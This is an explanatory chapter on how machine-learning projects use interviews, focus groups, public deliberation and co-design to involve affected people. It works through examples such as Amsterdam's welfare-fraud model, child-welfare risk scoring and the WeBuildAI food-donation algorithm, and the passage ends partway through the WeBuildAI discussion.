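# Interviews, Focus Groups and Public Deliberation in Machine-Learning Projects

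## What a machine-learning project decides, and who can be asked

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use the resulting models to judge loan applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and cities to choose which benefit claims to check. Engineers, managers and officials make most of the choices in such a project. Most of the affected people, meaning those whose lives the system's outputs change whether or not they use it, are not among these decision-makers. Affected people are part of a larger group called stakeholders, which includes anyone with an interest in the system, such as its users, operators and funders.

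Participatory AI is the research and practice that tries to give people outside the project team a say. *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025), from New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation (NYC OTI), gives officials written instructions for it and took effect in December 2025. Having a say can mean anything from answering a questionnaire to deciding that the system should not exist, so this section starts with the decisions a project involves.

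### Seven decisions

An imaginary city receives 10,000 applications for welfare benefits a year. About 500 are fraudulent, and investigators have time to check 1,000, which caseworkers currently choose by judgement. An official proposes a model that would score every application from 0 to 1 and rank them, so that investigators could start at the top. Amsterdam built a model of this kind, Smart Check, and shelved it after a pilot in 2023. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic investigation by Lighthouse Reports, documents the choices Amsterdam made.

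A project first has to decide whether to build a model at all. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, call this step a "viability assessment". It covers whether a model would improve on the current way of deciding and whether the organisation can build and maintain one. The invented city could instead hire investigators, check applications at random, or write a clearer form. The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* tells staff to define their problem and then confirm that it needs AI, and *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) recommends looking beyond targeting to options such as universal allocation or larger budgets. Outsiders seldom get to discuss whether to build. Public-sector interviewees told Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, that legislation had already mandated risk-assessment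 tools, which left only the question of how to use them. To address this gap, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, created a toolkit for discussing public-sector AI proposals at an early stage. In Amsterdam, the basic idea was contentious. The Pulitzer Center reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, was shocked when he saw the plan to score every applicant.

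Next the city has to choose what to predict. Its database has no column for "fraud", so it must use a stand-in: a court's finding, an investigator's note of an error, or a sum overpaid. After six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas (2019) concluded in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that a project's fairness often depends as much on this choice as on any property of the finished model. Black and colleagues recount that a model predicting the dollar amount of misreported tax selects quite different people for audit than one predicting whether the amount exceeds a fixed limit. In the invented city, a model that predicts any error would send investigators to people who misread the form, while one that predicts sums overpaid would probably send them to large households, whose benefits are larger. Amsterdam's target was "investigation-worthy", a label the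 city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

Next, the city chooses the data and the features, which are the facts about each applicant that the model uses. The city knows the truth only about applications it has already checked. If caseworkers used to be harsher on migrants, the model learns that harshness from their records. Testing may not reveal it because, as Passi and Barocas point out, nobody can tell when the model errs if the training and test records contain the same mislabelling. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of the beneficiary population. Checking can also change the outcome that the city wants to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives an example from child welfare, where an investigation and the services that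 follow it may alter a family's later risk, so the recorded outcome does not show what would have happened without them. Amsterdam's model used 15 features, covering areas such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None named gender or racial background, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies.

A fairness measure is a statistical test of whether a model treats groups alike. Amsterdam could have required that, among applicants flagged for investigation, equal shares of migrants and non-migrants turn out to have done nothing wrong. Or it could have required that equal shares of *all* migrant and *all* non-migrant applicants be investigated needlessly. A model that passes one test often fails the other. Amsterdam chose the second test because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

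The threshold is the score above which an application goes to an investigator (0.56 in Amsterdam). Suppose the invented city flags its 1,000 top-scoring applications and 300 prove fraudulent, so 700 people are investigated needlessly. If the city hires more investigators and lowers the threshold until it flags 2,000, it might find 400 frauds and investigate 1,600 people needlessly. The city can't use statistics alone to decide whether finding 100 more frauds justifies 900 more needless investigations. The answer depends partly on what an investigation involves. Amsterdam's investigators could request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

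The project also decides whether the caseworker sees the score or only a flag, and whether she may overrule it. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, describes a chain of three employees. One checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also planned training and work instructions to counter automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much.

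The last decisions concern appeals. Applicants can contest a score only if they know it exists, so the city must decide what its letters disclose, who hears complaints, and whether a successful complaint leads it to correct one file or repair the model. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal written for the Council of Europe, make access to remedy part of assessing a system's impact. They ask project teams to judge how far anyone could restore a harmed person to their earlier situation, which may not be very far for an applicant who lost a flat while the city held back a payment.

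| Decision | Affected people in the invented city |
|---|---|
| Whether to build | All applicants; caseworkers whose judgement the model would replace |
| What to predict | Applicants who make honest mistakes; households with large claims |
| Data and features | People the city investigated before, whose files become training data; applicants who resemble them |
| Fairness measure | Members of groups that the model wrongly flags more often |
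| Threshold | Applicants with scores near the cut-off; investigators, whose workload it sets |
| How staff use the output | Flagged applicants and their families; caseworkers |
| Appeals | Wrongly flagged applicants, above all those without an adviser |

Every row includes applicants, but they differ from row to row. A caseworker is the best person to ask how colleagues treat a flag, but has no particular standing to speak for the person who receives the letter.

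The timing of consultation matters as well as the choice of people. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, advises public bodies that buy AI systems to engage communities before deployment if they can, and to use the request for information, an early step in a purchase, to compare possible systems with residents' concerns. It is less clear how early projects consult people. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes a pattern in which people give short-term input in a single phase while experts keep control of problem definition and deployment. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a catalogue of 131 participatory records, instead finds participation documented most often at problem formulation and rarely in model building. The catalogue includes many community-led initiatives, which may explain some of the difference.

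### Six ways of asking

Several of the descriptions below draw on Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Sustainability in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants.

- In an interview, a researcher puts questions to one person, in a fixed order or more loosely. The person answers the researcher and does not hear what other participants think.
- A focus group brings together a handful of people whom the project team has invited, and a moderator asks their opinions on a particular issue. Participants hear and react to one another, but the team decides what to make of the talk.
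- A design workshop gives participants something to make or alter, such as a storyboard, a role-play or a prototype. Designers work alongside them, and the product is a proposal for some part of the system.
- A public hearing is a meeting that anyone may attend and where people address officials in turn. They do not discuss the matter among themselves.
- An open deliberative meeting is also one that anyone may attend. Here, though, participants discuss reasons and options with one another.
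- For a randomly selected panel, organisers draw members by lot, usually so that the group mirrors the population, and give them information and time to discuss a question. The family includes the citizens' jury (12 to 24 people over two to seven days), the larger citizens' assembly, and the deliberative poll, which surveys participants' opinions after discussion.

### Three purposes and three traditions

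People organise these events for different purposes. Input-gathering means collecting people's experiences, needs or preferences for a project team to interpret and use as it chooses. In co-design, participants and designers make parts of a system together. In political deliberation, people who disagree exchange reasons in public, aiming for a judgement with a claim to authority over all of them. The invented city would be gathering input if it asked applicants how a fraud letter had affected them, and co-designing if it rewrote the letter and the caseworker's screen with them. It would need political deliberation to reach a decision that both applicants and taxpayers could accept on whether to score applicants at all.

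Official guidance tends not to distinguish between the purposes of engagement. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for public agencies, lists trust, harm prevention, better tool performance and democratic participation as reasons to engage communities. A few good focus groups could help prevent harm and improve a tool's performance, but it is hard to see how they could provide democratic participation.

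Some of the confusion comes from older traditions that practitioners draw on, often without saying which. *Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025), an essay written after a Paris symposium on participatory AI, identifies three of these traditions.

Participatory action research and the closely related community-based participatory research have been used since at least the 1970s in fields such as education, social work and urban planning. They aim to move decision-making power to the people most directly affected by a project. They rely on long partnerships, for example between academics and community organisations, and tend to produce small, custom systems. Young doubts that they transfer easily to commercial AI, which operates across countless communities at once.

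Participatory design began in the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s as a way to strengthen workers. According to Young, it has since drifted towards improving products for a particular context. This shift makes it easier for technology companies to adopt. Participatory design also tends to focus on users at the expense of other affected people, and gives participants few chances to challenge the premise of a system.

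Deliberative democracy comes from political philosophy and concerns legitimacy, or how anyone can defensibly decide on behalf of the public. Practitioners usually draw a random, stratified sample and ask its members to work through their differences in dialogue. Young's example is the community forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which thousands of people from around the world considered questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. She admires the scale but finds the results abstract. She also worries that the opinions of people with little at stake dilute those of the people most at risk, whom she advises consulting first.

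The three traditions don't correspond one-to-one with purposes. Researchers in all three hold interviews, so input-gathering isn't specific to any of them. Action research can end in a jointly built tool or in a political campaign against one. Participatory design once had an openly political side, which Delgado and colleagues observe that co-design typically lacks. A deliberative method can also serve only to gather input, as when a company convenes a forum, receives polling results and remains free to do as it likes with them, however good the discussion was. Young's third tradition relies on selection by lot, and open deliberative meetings hardly figure in it.

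### Two tools for comparing methods

The older tool is the ladder in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks arrangements by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein drew on her experience with American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are "nonparticipation". Informing, consultation and placation are degrees of "tokenism", because officials keep the right to decide. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are degrees of citizen power.

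Arnstein classed surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings as consultation, which she thought a sham when nothing else accompanied it. One of her reasons, which still holds, was that people may answer without knowing their options. Survey after survey "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women did not know what else was possible, and they might have ranked the playgrounds lower if they had known they could have a free prepaid health insurance plan. Applicants in the invented city are in much the same position if the city asks them about the wording of its fraud letter and they do not know that it could drop the model.

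The ladder is still in use. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies it to AI governance and places many "participatory" initiatives in the tokenistic middle, including user surveys and one-off consultations that create no enforceable right of influence. The two Alan Turing Institute documents by Leslie and colleagues use a similar scale (inform, consult, partner, empower) and match methods to it. A focus group can count as consulting or partnering, and a citizens' jury as anything from informing to empowering, so the method alone does not determine the level of participation. The Council of Europe proposal includes only one open meeting, a forum where experts speak and the audience asks questions, and places it at the bottom, under "inform". Its table of methods contains no open deliberative meeting.

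Arnstein conceded that her ladder was a simplification, because neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, judged it "obsolete" as an analytic tool. He argued that on the ladder, more power for citizens is better by definition, although advice is sometimes the more suitable role. He also noted that the ladder predates much of the work on deliberation and on recruiting participants. He replaced it with three separate questions.

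Participants can range from paid representatives of organised interests, through unpaid citizens with a deep interest in the issue and people chosen by lot, to anyone who turns up. They may listen, state preferences, develop preferences, bargain, deliberate, or leave the decision to technical experts. Those with the least authority only educate themselves, while those with more may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or make the decision themselves.

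Fung himself classifies the public hearing and the deliberative poll, and he treats the New England town meeting as the classic case of direct authority. The other entries extend his categories to the methods that AI projects use.

| Method | Who takes part | How they communicate | What authority they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | People the team picks | State experiences and preferences to a researcher | Advice |
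| Focus group | A small group the team picks | State preferences; develop them somewhat by hearing others | Advice, occasionally a share in setting the agenda |
| Design workshop | Invited users, staff or affected people, with designers | Develop preferences and negotiate over a concrete design | Advice, or joint control of the part they make |
| Public hearing | Anyone who comes | A few state preferences to officials; most listen | Advice |
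| Open deliberative meeting | Anyone who comes, sometimes after targeted recruitment | Deliberate with one another | Anything from swaying opinion to deciding outright |
| Randomly selected panel | People drawn by lot | Learn and develop preferences; juries and assemblies also deliberate towards a joint answer | Usually advice, more if the sponsor grants it |

The hearing and the open deliberative meeting admit the same people but differ in how those people talk. The panel has much the same kind of talk as the deliberative meeting, but with different participants. That difference matters because Fung finds that people who choose to attend open meetings tend to be wealthier and better educated than the public at large, unless the topic affects the poor more, as welfare checks might. Authority is the hardest entry to infer from a method's name. Filling it in for a real project requires looking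 for decision influence, a documented link between what participants said and what the project then decided.

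## Gathering input through interviews and focus groups

Participatory AI projects gather input most often through interviews and focus groups. A city that wants to know how a fraud letter affects the people who receive it, for example, will probably use one of these methods. Both produce hours of talk, but engineers need something much shorter, such as a list of requirements. The person who turns the talk into that list nearly always works for the project team.

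### From talk to requirements

The team starts by deciding whose experience it needs. In interviews with Delgado and colleagues, practitioners reported that project owners often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder and how participants would interact. The team then has to recruit these people. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, a study of 171 women in North Carolina, describes its recruitment in unusual detail. The researchers wanted women who had recently been pregnant, hoped to be again, and would talk about medical risk and the Zika virus. They advertised through community events, radio, flyers and online groups. They paid participants in webcams and gift cards, doubled the gift card to $80 halfway through to increase enrolment, and offered $30 to those who needed childcare. The women who enrolled were still mostly white and well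 educated, with fairly high incomes.

The next step is to write a question guide, a list of open questions that the interviewer asks in roughly the same order each time, with follow-ups when an answer is surprising or lacks detail. The North Carolina researchers first tried theirs on a group of five women. The choice of questions affects which concerns people raise. If the invented city asks "What was unclear in the letter?", applicants will talk about the wording, and anyone who objects to the scoring itself has to change the subject to say so.

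The team records the session and transcribes it word for word. Analysts then code the transcript, which means giving each passage a short label for its topic. They usually create the labels as they read and define them in a codebook. In North Carolina, two analysts coded every transcript separately, compared results and resolved their differences through discussion, ending with 85 codes. The team then develops themes from the codes and uses the themes to write requirements.

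Suppose an applicant in the invented city says, "After the second letter I stopped opening my post." An analyst might code this as "fear of official mail" or "too many letters" and group it under the theme "letters cause anxiety". A designer working from that theme might then require the letter's first paragraph to say that payments will continue. Each step is reasonable, but the applicant may have meant that nobody should suspect her because of a score. By this point her sentence is one of forty under the same heading, and she isn't there to correct the interpretation.

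Participants usually don't see what happens to their words once analysts start coding them. Using two analysts guards against careless or eccentric coding, but both work for the team, and their agreement doesn't show whether the speaker would accept the code. The synthesis is therefore the team's own work, even when every quotation in it is accurate. The synthesis also makes it hard to establish later whether participants influenced a decision, unless the team records which quotations led to each code and which codes led to each requirement.

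### How a focus group differs from a deliberative meeting

A focus group follows the same steps but adds interaction between participants. For example, one applicant might mention a home visit, which reminds another of hers. Baillie's *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data* points out that a focus group's data come from this interaction, whereas an interview is a dialogue in which the researcher's questions set the agenda. *Focus Groups*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, adds that the object of study is the group and its interactions, so a focus group isn't a cheap way to interview eight people at once.

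Members of a focus group have no duty to weigh reasons, unlike participants in an open deliberative meeting, although the two can look very similar because people sit in a circle and respond to one another. Focus group members can say that they dislike home visits without explaining why, or hear a good argument for visits and ignore it. They don't have to reach a judgement, and they aren't accountable to anyone outside the room. The moderator succeeds by getting their views on record, even if those views are incompatible.

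People in focus groups often don't voice their opinions. The North Carolina researchers asked their groups whether Zika had affected their views on abortion, and looked for any woman who contradicted an earlier speaker. They found dissent in one of six face-to-face groups, three of six video groups, and five of six groups in each of two text-only formats, where the women could not see one another. Nobody in the face-to-face groups declined to answer, so the lack of dissent there wasn't simply abstention. There were only six groups per format, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the exact ratio means little. But a participant in a video group said that "it was still challenging to share opposing views", although everyone had been respectful.

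When nobody in a focus group objects, the moderator may record that and go on to the next question. People in a deliberative meeting may be just as reticent, but their silence defeats the purpose of the meeting, so a good facilitator would look for the missing argument.

### What each method brings out

*Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised study of the two methods. The researchers recruited 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to talk about how they seek health care, and assigned 310 of them to 40 focus groups and the other 40 men to individual interviews. *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, an FHI 360 blog post by a colleague of some of the researchers, adds that the same person led every session using the same 13 questions, and that the researchers measured breadth by counting the distinct answers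 to one question, about the most common health problems in the city's African American community.

Two smaller Dutch studies report similar counts. In *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test*, Rhebergen, Visser and colleagues (2012) asked student nurses what would make them take or refuse a test for susceptibility to hand eczema. In *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024) asked patients, relatives, clinicians and policy experts about a new kind of surgery for bleeding in the brain.

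| Study | Interviews: people and distinct ideas | Focus groups: people and distinct ideas | Ideas per person, interviews and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues | 40 people, 31 ideas | 310 people, 32 ideas | 0.78 and 0.10 |
| Rhebergen and colleagues | 15 people, 29 ideas | 33 people, 30 ideas | 1.9 and 0.9 |
| Woudstra and colleagues | 17 people, 58 themes | 18 people, 34 themes | 3.4 and 1.9 |

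The first and last rows seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Guest and colleagues compared equal numbers of sessions and found almost no difference in the total. Woudstra and colleagues compared roughly equal numbers of people, in five short groups against 17 interviewees, most of whom they spoke to twice. In all three studies, interviews produced more ideas per person, but groups did at least as well per session: in Durham, 40 groups roughly matched 40 interviews, and among the student nurses, five groups roughly matched 15. A project that can reach only 20 families harmed by a system will therefore learn more by interviewing them one at a time.

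Interviews also take much more work. The interviews on brain surgery took 315 hours, including 140 for transcription, while the focus groups took 95 hours. Each theme took about twice as much time to find in the interviews. Some of the extra themes may have been minor, but others were useful, such as which patients a clinical trial should admit.

Guest and colleagues' more surprising result is that all ten sensitive topics in the Durham study came up in more focus groups than interviews. The difference was statistically significant for four topics, and two of the ten came up only in groups. The study counted unprompted remarks about the speaker's own experience of something highly personal, taboo, illegal or stigmatised. Men disclosed mental illness, for example, in 15 of the 40 groups and six of the 40 interviews. This contradicts the usual advice, repeated in guidance from the health-education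 organisation ETR, not to use focus groups for very sensitive information. Perhaps one man's candour encouraged the next. FHI 360 also notes that the interviewer was a white woman, and a Black man might speak more freely to her in the company of other Black men.

The researchers counted sessions, and each group session held nearly eight men, so the higher count for groups doesn't show that each man was more open in one. If each man in a group had been as likely to disclose mental illness as a man on his own (six in 40, or 15 percent), and had decided independently, about 29 of the 40 groups should have had at least one disclosure. Only 15 did, perhaps partly because each man had a smaller share of the talking time. The groups did better per session for a team that wants to learn which sensitive topics exist, but this is no reason to think that a particular frightened person will speak up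 more easily in front of seven others.

### Asking people what is fair

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to find out how people think a model should treat one family compared with another. They studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which since 2016 has given hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score for each report of child maltreatment. They interviewed 12 people by video for about 90 minutes each. Four were parents and eight were social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. Participants thought aloud while they explored synthetic cases modelled on the county's data.

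The 12 participants first judged, for each of 14 pairs of cases, whether a fair tool would rate both children alike or put one ahead. All 12 agreed on one pair, in which one allegation was plainly more serious. On a pair that differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal treatment. A majority agreed on 11 of the 14 pairs, and at least ten people agreed on five, so Cheng and colleagues slightly understate the consensus when they describe little agreement in most scenarios. The disagreements tended to concern factors that matter a good deal in practice, such as age and family structure.

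The interviewers also asked about three general approaches to fairness for each of five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants favoured equal error rates across groups in two-thirds of answers. Support was lower for requiring the tool to call equal shares of each group high-risk (43 percent) and for leaving the characteristic out of the model (42 percent).

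The interviews showed that these percentages are less reliable than they look, because participants understood the question differently. Some took it to be whether a fair tool must have equal rates, some whether equal rates would be enough, and some whether anyone should force the tool to have them. One parent rejected equal shares of high-risk ratings because balancing the figures would mean "manipulating the situation". Another liked the idea of similar rates but didn't think a tool had to have them to be fair. Both answers counted as "no", and a questionnaire would have added them together without showing how they differed.

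Other researchers have tried to feed such judgements directly into a model. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, showed 43 people pairs of individuals from a criminal-reoffending dataset and offered four answers: treat the two alike, treat the first at least as well, treat the second at least as well, or no constraint. Each answer becomes a mathematical limit on the model. Write *h*(A) for the probability that the model gives person A the favourable result. If a respondent thinks B deserves to do at least as well as A, the model breaks the limit when

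*h*(A) − *h*(B) > γ,

where γ is a tolerance. Say A has an 80 percent chance of the good result, B has 50 percent, and γ is 0.1. The gap is 0.3, which leaves an excess of 0.2. The method multiplies the excess by the share of respondents who made that demand, so if a quarter of them did, it counts as 0.05. The average of these amounts over all the pairs shown must stay below a second number, η, and the computer then looks for the most accurate model that satisfies this.

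This method elegantly skips the coding stage, since no analyst has to interpret a transcript. The team still has discretion, though, because somebody must choose γ and η, which determine how much unfairness the model may still have. The formula also gives little weight to a demand that few people make, whatever their reasons. Jung and colleagues used each person's judgements separately in their experiment, so the 43 people never had to agree. Their ideas of fairness varied a great deal, as did the amount of accuracy a model would lose by satisfying them.

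*Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, describes using an online questionnaire, without any conversation, to ask a much larger public about the design of a whole machine-learning pipeline. Visitors to a music-themed citizen-science website played a game of spotting AI-generated songs and then faced eight decisions about a hypothetical model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. Four decisions concerned the model itself: which of nine racial and ethnic groups' data to train on (511 possible combinations), whether to use race and sex (4), how to process income (4), and whether to prefer a simple or a complex model (2). Together, these give 16,352 possible models. The other four decisions concerned evaluation and brought the total to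 784,896 combinations. The researchers computed all of them.

Usable answers came from 517 people. Asked which training data to use, about half chose to keep every group's data, out of 511 possible combinations. The second most popular choice was to use only white people's data. The most popular evaluation strategy avoided merging all minorities into a single group, a common shortcut in fairness research. The most popular model was close to the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Respondents split almost evenly between two fairness measures. One compared the share of insured people the model recognises in each racial group, and the other compared how often the model is right in each group when it predicts that someone has insurance.

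Simson and colleagues suspect that their introductory text influenced that last answer, and they present the work as a demonstration with a convenience sample. No real insurance decisions depended on the results. The data show only which options respondents ticked, not why half of them preferred one fairness measure, whether they had understood the other, or what might have changed their minds. The researchers sensibly handled the tie by analysing both measures, but they made that decision themselves.

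### The case for asking in private

Replacing interviews and focus groups with a public meeting would be worse for many of the people a system affects.

Interviews suit the 700 applicants whom the invented city investigates needlessly, because speaking at an open meeting would mean telling their neighbours that the city had suspected them of fraud. *Tell people and lose what I have*, a study of the 2025 mpox outbreak in Sierra Leone, used focus groups for health workers, contact tracers and community members, but individual interviews for all 42 survivors. The researchers judged genital symptoms, suspected sexual exposure and disclosure to family or employers too sensitive to discuss in a group.

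Even if her neighbours can't hear, an applicant who criticises the benefits office to one of its officials may worry about what will happen to her claim. In *Using focus groups to understand causes for morale decline*, a study of doctors in training, current chief residents led the groups. The researchers acknowledged that trainees might have felt pressured to attend and held back criticism, although they thought from what people said that this hadn't happened. The sensible precaution is to use an outside interviewer who keeps names from the agency. Woudstra and colleagues took a similar but partial precaution by using moderators who had no role in treating brain haemorrhage, but two of the researchers who invited patients were also some of those patients' doctors.

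Interviews also let a team choose whom to recruit, whereas an open meeting gets whoever turns up. The team can write to people whom investigators cleared, find those who speak another language, and visit those who can't travel at home. A team may still leave out people it could reach. Cheng and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to interview parents who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system. The caution is understandable, but it meant that the parents in the study were not the ones the tool would score.

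The best argument for interviews and focus groups is probably the detail they provide. One of the social-work students told Cheng and colleagues that children under five may have fewer adults watching them because they aren't at school yet, so older children may generate more reports without suffering more abuse. This identifies a flaw in using reports as evidence of abuse, which a vote on fairness measures would not have revealed.

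### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that a team talks to people once and never comes back. A model's threshold, data and use all change after the interviews end, while the team has only the participants' original answers. Delgado and colleagues found an extreme case in which a participant trained a model of their own preferences that would keep voting for them on resource allocation for an unspecified time, even if they changed their mind. Defenders of single-round interviews can answer that some questions, such as whether a letter is readable, need only one conversation, and that nothing stops a team from holding a second round. Woudstra and colleagues held one, but interviewed only three patients in it, compared with seven in the first. A team that wants repeated contact has to budget for it and expect to lose people, perhaps the sickest or busiest first.

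Another worry is that the team fixes the options before anyone speaks. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate choices that others have defined. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes the case in detail using San Francisco's school assignment system, which is a matching algorithm rather than a machine-learning model. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's schools as they liked, and the algorithm tried to satisfy the rankings. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system because families were unhappy and schools remained segregated.

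Robertson and Salehi attribute the trouble to the assumptions that people already have fixed preferences over the options, that those preferences express everything they need, and that adding them up gives what is best for the group. None of these assumptions held in San Francisco. Parents had 72 elementary schools to research and relied on school tours and one another. White, well-off parents reported that their peers all favoured the same few schools. A family without a car could not send a child to a distant school that had no bus, however highly they might have ranked it. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in its own neighbourhoods, which parents could not express by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

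This is a strong argument against rankings and tick-boxes, and it applies to the fixed answers in Jung and colleagues' experiment. It is much weaker against interviews. Robertson and Salehi learned about the buses by interviewing parents. Open questions let people reject the premise, and even a questionnaire can allow this. Simson and colleagues added "suggest an alternative option" to every decision, and a few respondents used it to make detailed proposals. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can be useful, particularly for building trust where participants have roughly equal power and resources. But open questions can't widen the team's mandate. If an applicant says the city should drop the model, the interviewer may have nobody to pass this on to.

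Interviews also do not, by themselves, expose people to opposing views. San Francisco parents who had struggled to put together a list of schools then defended it staunchly as the best reflection of their child's interests, and nothing in the process required them to hear from a family that the popular schools had shut out. Interviewers can, however, introduce other views. In their second round, Woudstra and colleagues anonymously presented each interviewee with rival claims from other participants. Four-fifths of the exchanges in that round dealt with someone else's opinion, and the share of themes that more than one kind of stakeholder addressed rose from 25 to 58 percent. People can thus respond to opposing views without meeting those who hold them, which matters for anyone who depends on the agency.

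That reply has limits. The researcher chooses which claims to carry from one person to the next and how to word them, and participants can't press each other on evasive answers. They end up with better-informed individual views but no joint one. Cheng and colleagues faced this problem when they considered how to use their participants' conflicting judgements in a model. They mention settling the conflicts through a voting rule that combines people's rankings or through deliberation among the stakeholders, but they tried neither.

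Another risk is that a team presents input as consent. If twenty applicants help the invented city reword its letter, a press release might say that the city developed its fraud model "with benefit recipients", even though they agreed only to an interview and a recording. Simson and colleagues warn against this kind of "participation washing" and against manufactured consent. The fault arguably lies with the press release, since a dishonest agency could misuse a public meeting in the same way. As a safeguard, Simson and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how the input will count and telling participants. They also suggest giving the public a veto, so that participants rule out options and developers choose among the rest.

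Such a promise would make it much easier to check whether the respondents influenced a decision, but they still would not be a public that can decide for others. Most of the 517 people on the music website will never need American public health insurance, and a sizeable group voted to train the model only on data from white people.

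## Co-design with the people concerned

In co-design, participants stay involved as their ideas become a letter, a caseworker's screen or a rule that ranks applicants, so they can object if the result isn't what they had in mind. Visitors to the music website, by contrast, picked from options that researchers had drawn up, and the researchers decided what to do with the answers.

### From union bargaining to product design

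Co-design grew out of projects in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes their aim as "workplace democracy", a system of structured talks that would give workers more control over wages and the allocation of tasks. In one version, the Collective Resource Approach, workers shared knowledge about new technology so that their unions could negotiate better with employers. The approach also looked for ways to introduce the technology that would suit both sides. The participants therefore had unions that could keep bargaining after a workshop ended.

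Large American companies took up participatory design in the same decades, mainly for office technology, but their aim was to make better products sooner and at lower cost. They involved users because the designers knew little about daily office work. Birhane and colleagues describe this as technical work that participants did for the sake of efficiency. Consumers might get a better product, but the people who helped design it did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

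People have used the terms loosely ever since. Participatory design in the strict sense keeps the Scandinavian aim, and Delgado and colleagues characterise it as mixing diverse voices and challenging power structures. Co-design requires only that people make something jointly, as when the invented city redesigns the caseworker's screen with its caseworkers. That project would be participatory design in the strict sense if the caseworkers' union could use what the caseworkers learned to bargain over whether managers may punish someone for ignoring a score.

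### How WeBuildAI worked

The fullest early example of co-designing an algorithm comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and each made over 100 of these choices on a busy day. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so choosing the shortest drives would favour wealthier recipients.

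In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing this algorithm with 23 participants: three employees, six volunteers, six donors and eight people from recipient organisations. They paid participants $10 an hour. The algorithm would consider eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area served and the time since an organisation's last donation. The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed.

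In the first session, each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which one should get a donation. A program then worked out which weights would best explain the participant's choices. It gave each recipient a score

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x,

where x lists the recipient's values on the factors, scaled from 0 to 1, and βᵢ lists the weights that participant i seems to attach to them. Suppose a volunteer's choices imply a weight of −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty. A distant pantry in a poor area, with values of 0.5 and 0.8, scores −1 + 2.4 = 1.4. A nearby one in a richer area, with values of 0.1 and 0.3, scores −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so her model would send the food to the distant pantry.

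Participants could then write their own scoring rule, awarding points for each factor. The 15 people who completed every session compared their two models, looked at the cases where these disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model the program had learned and five chose their own rule. One man's learned model predicted 90 percent of his answers to new pairs and his written rule only 76 percent, but he chose the rule because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. More worryingly, an employee's written rule favoured poor areas, while her learned model emphasised travel time because the pairs had reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model. The method of asking can evidently affect which values a person's model contains.

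For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. The groups' votes do not count equally. All but one of the participants asked about this thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The average of their proposals gave staff 46 percent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

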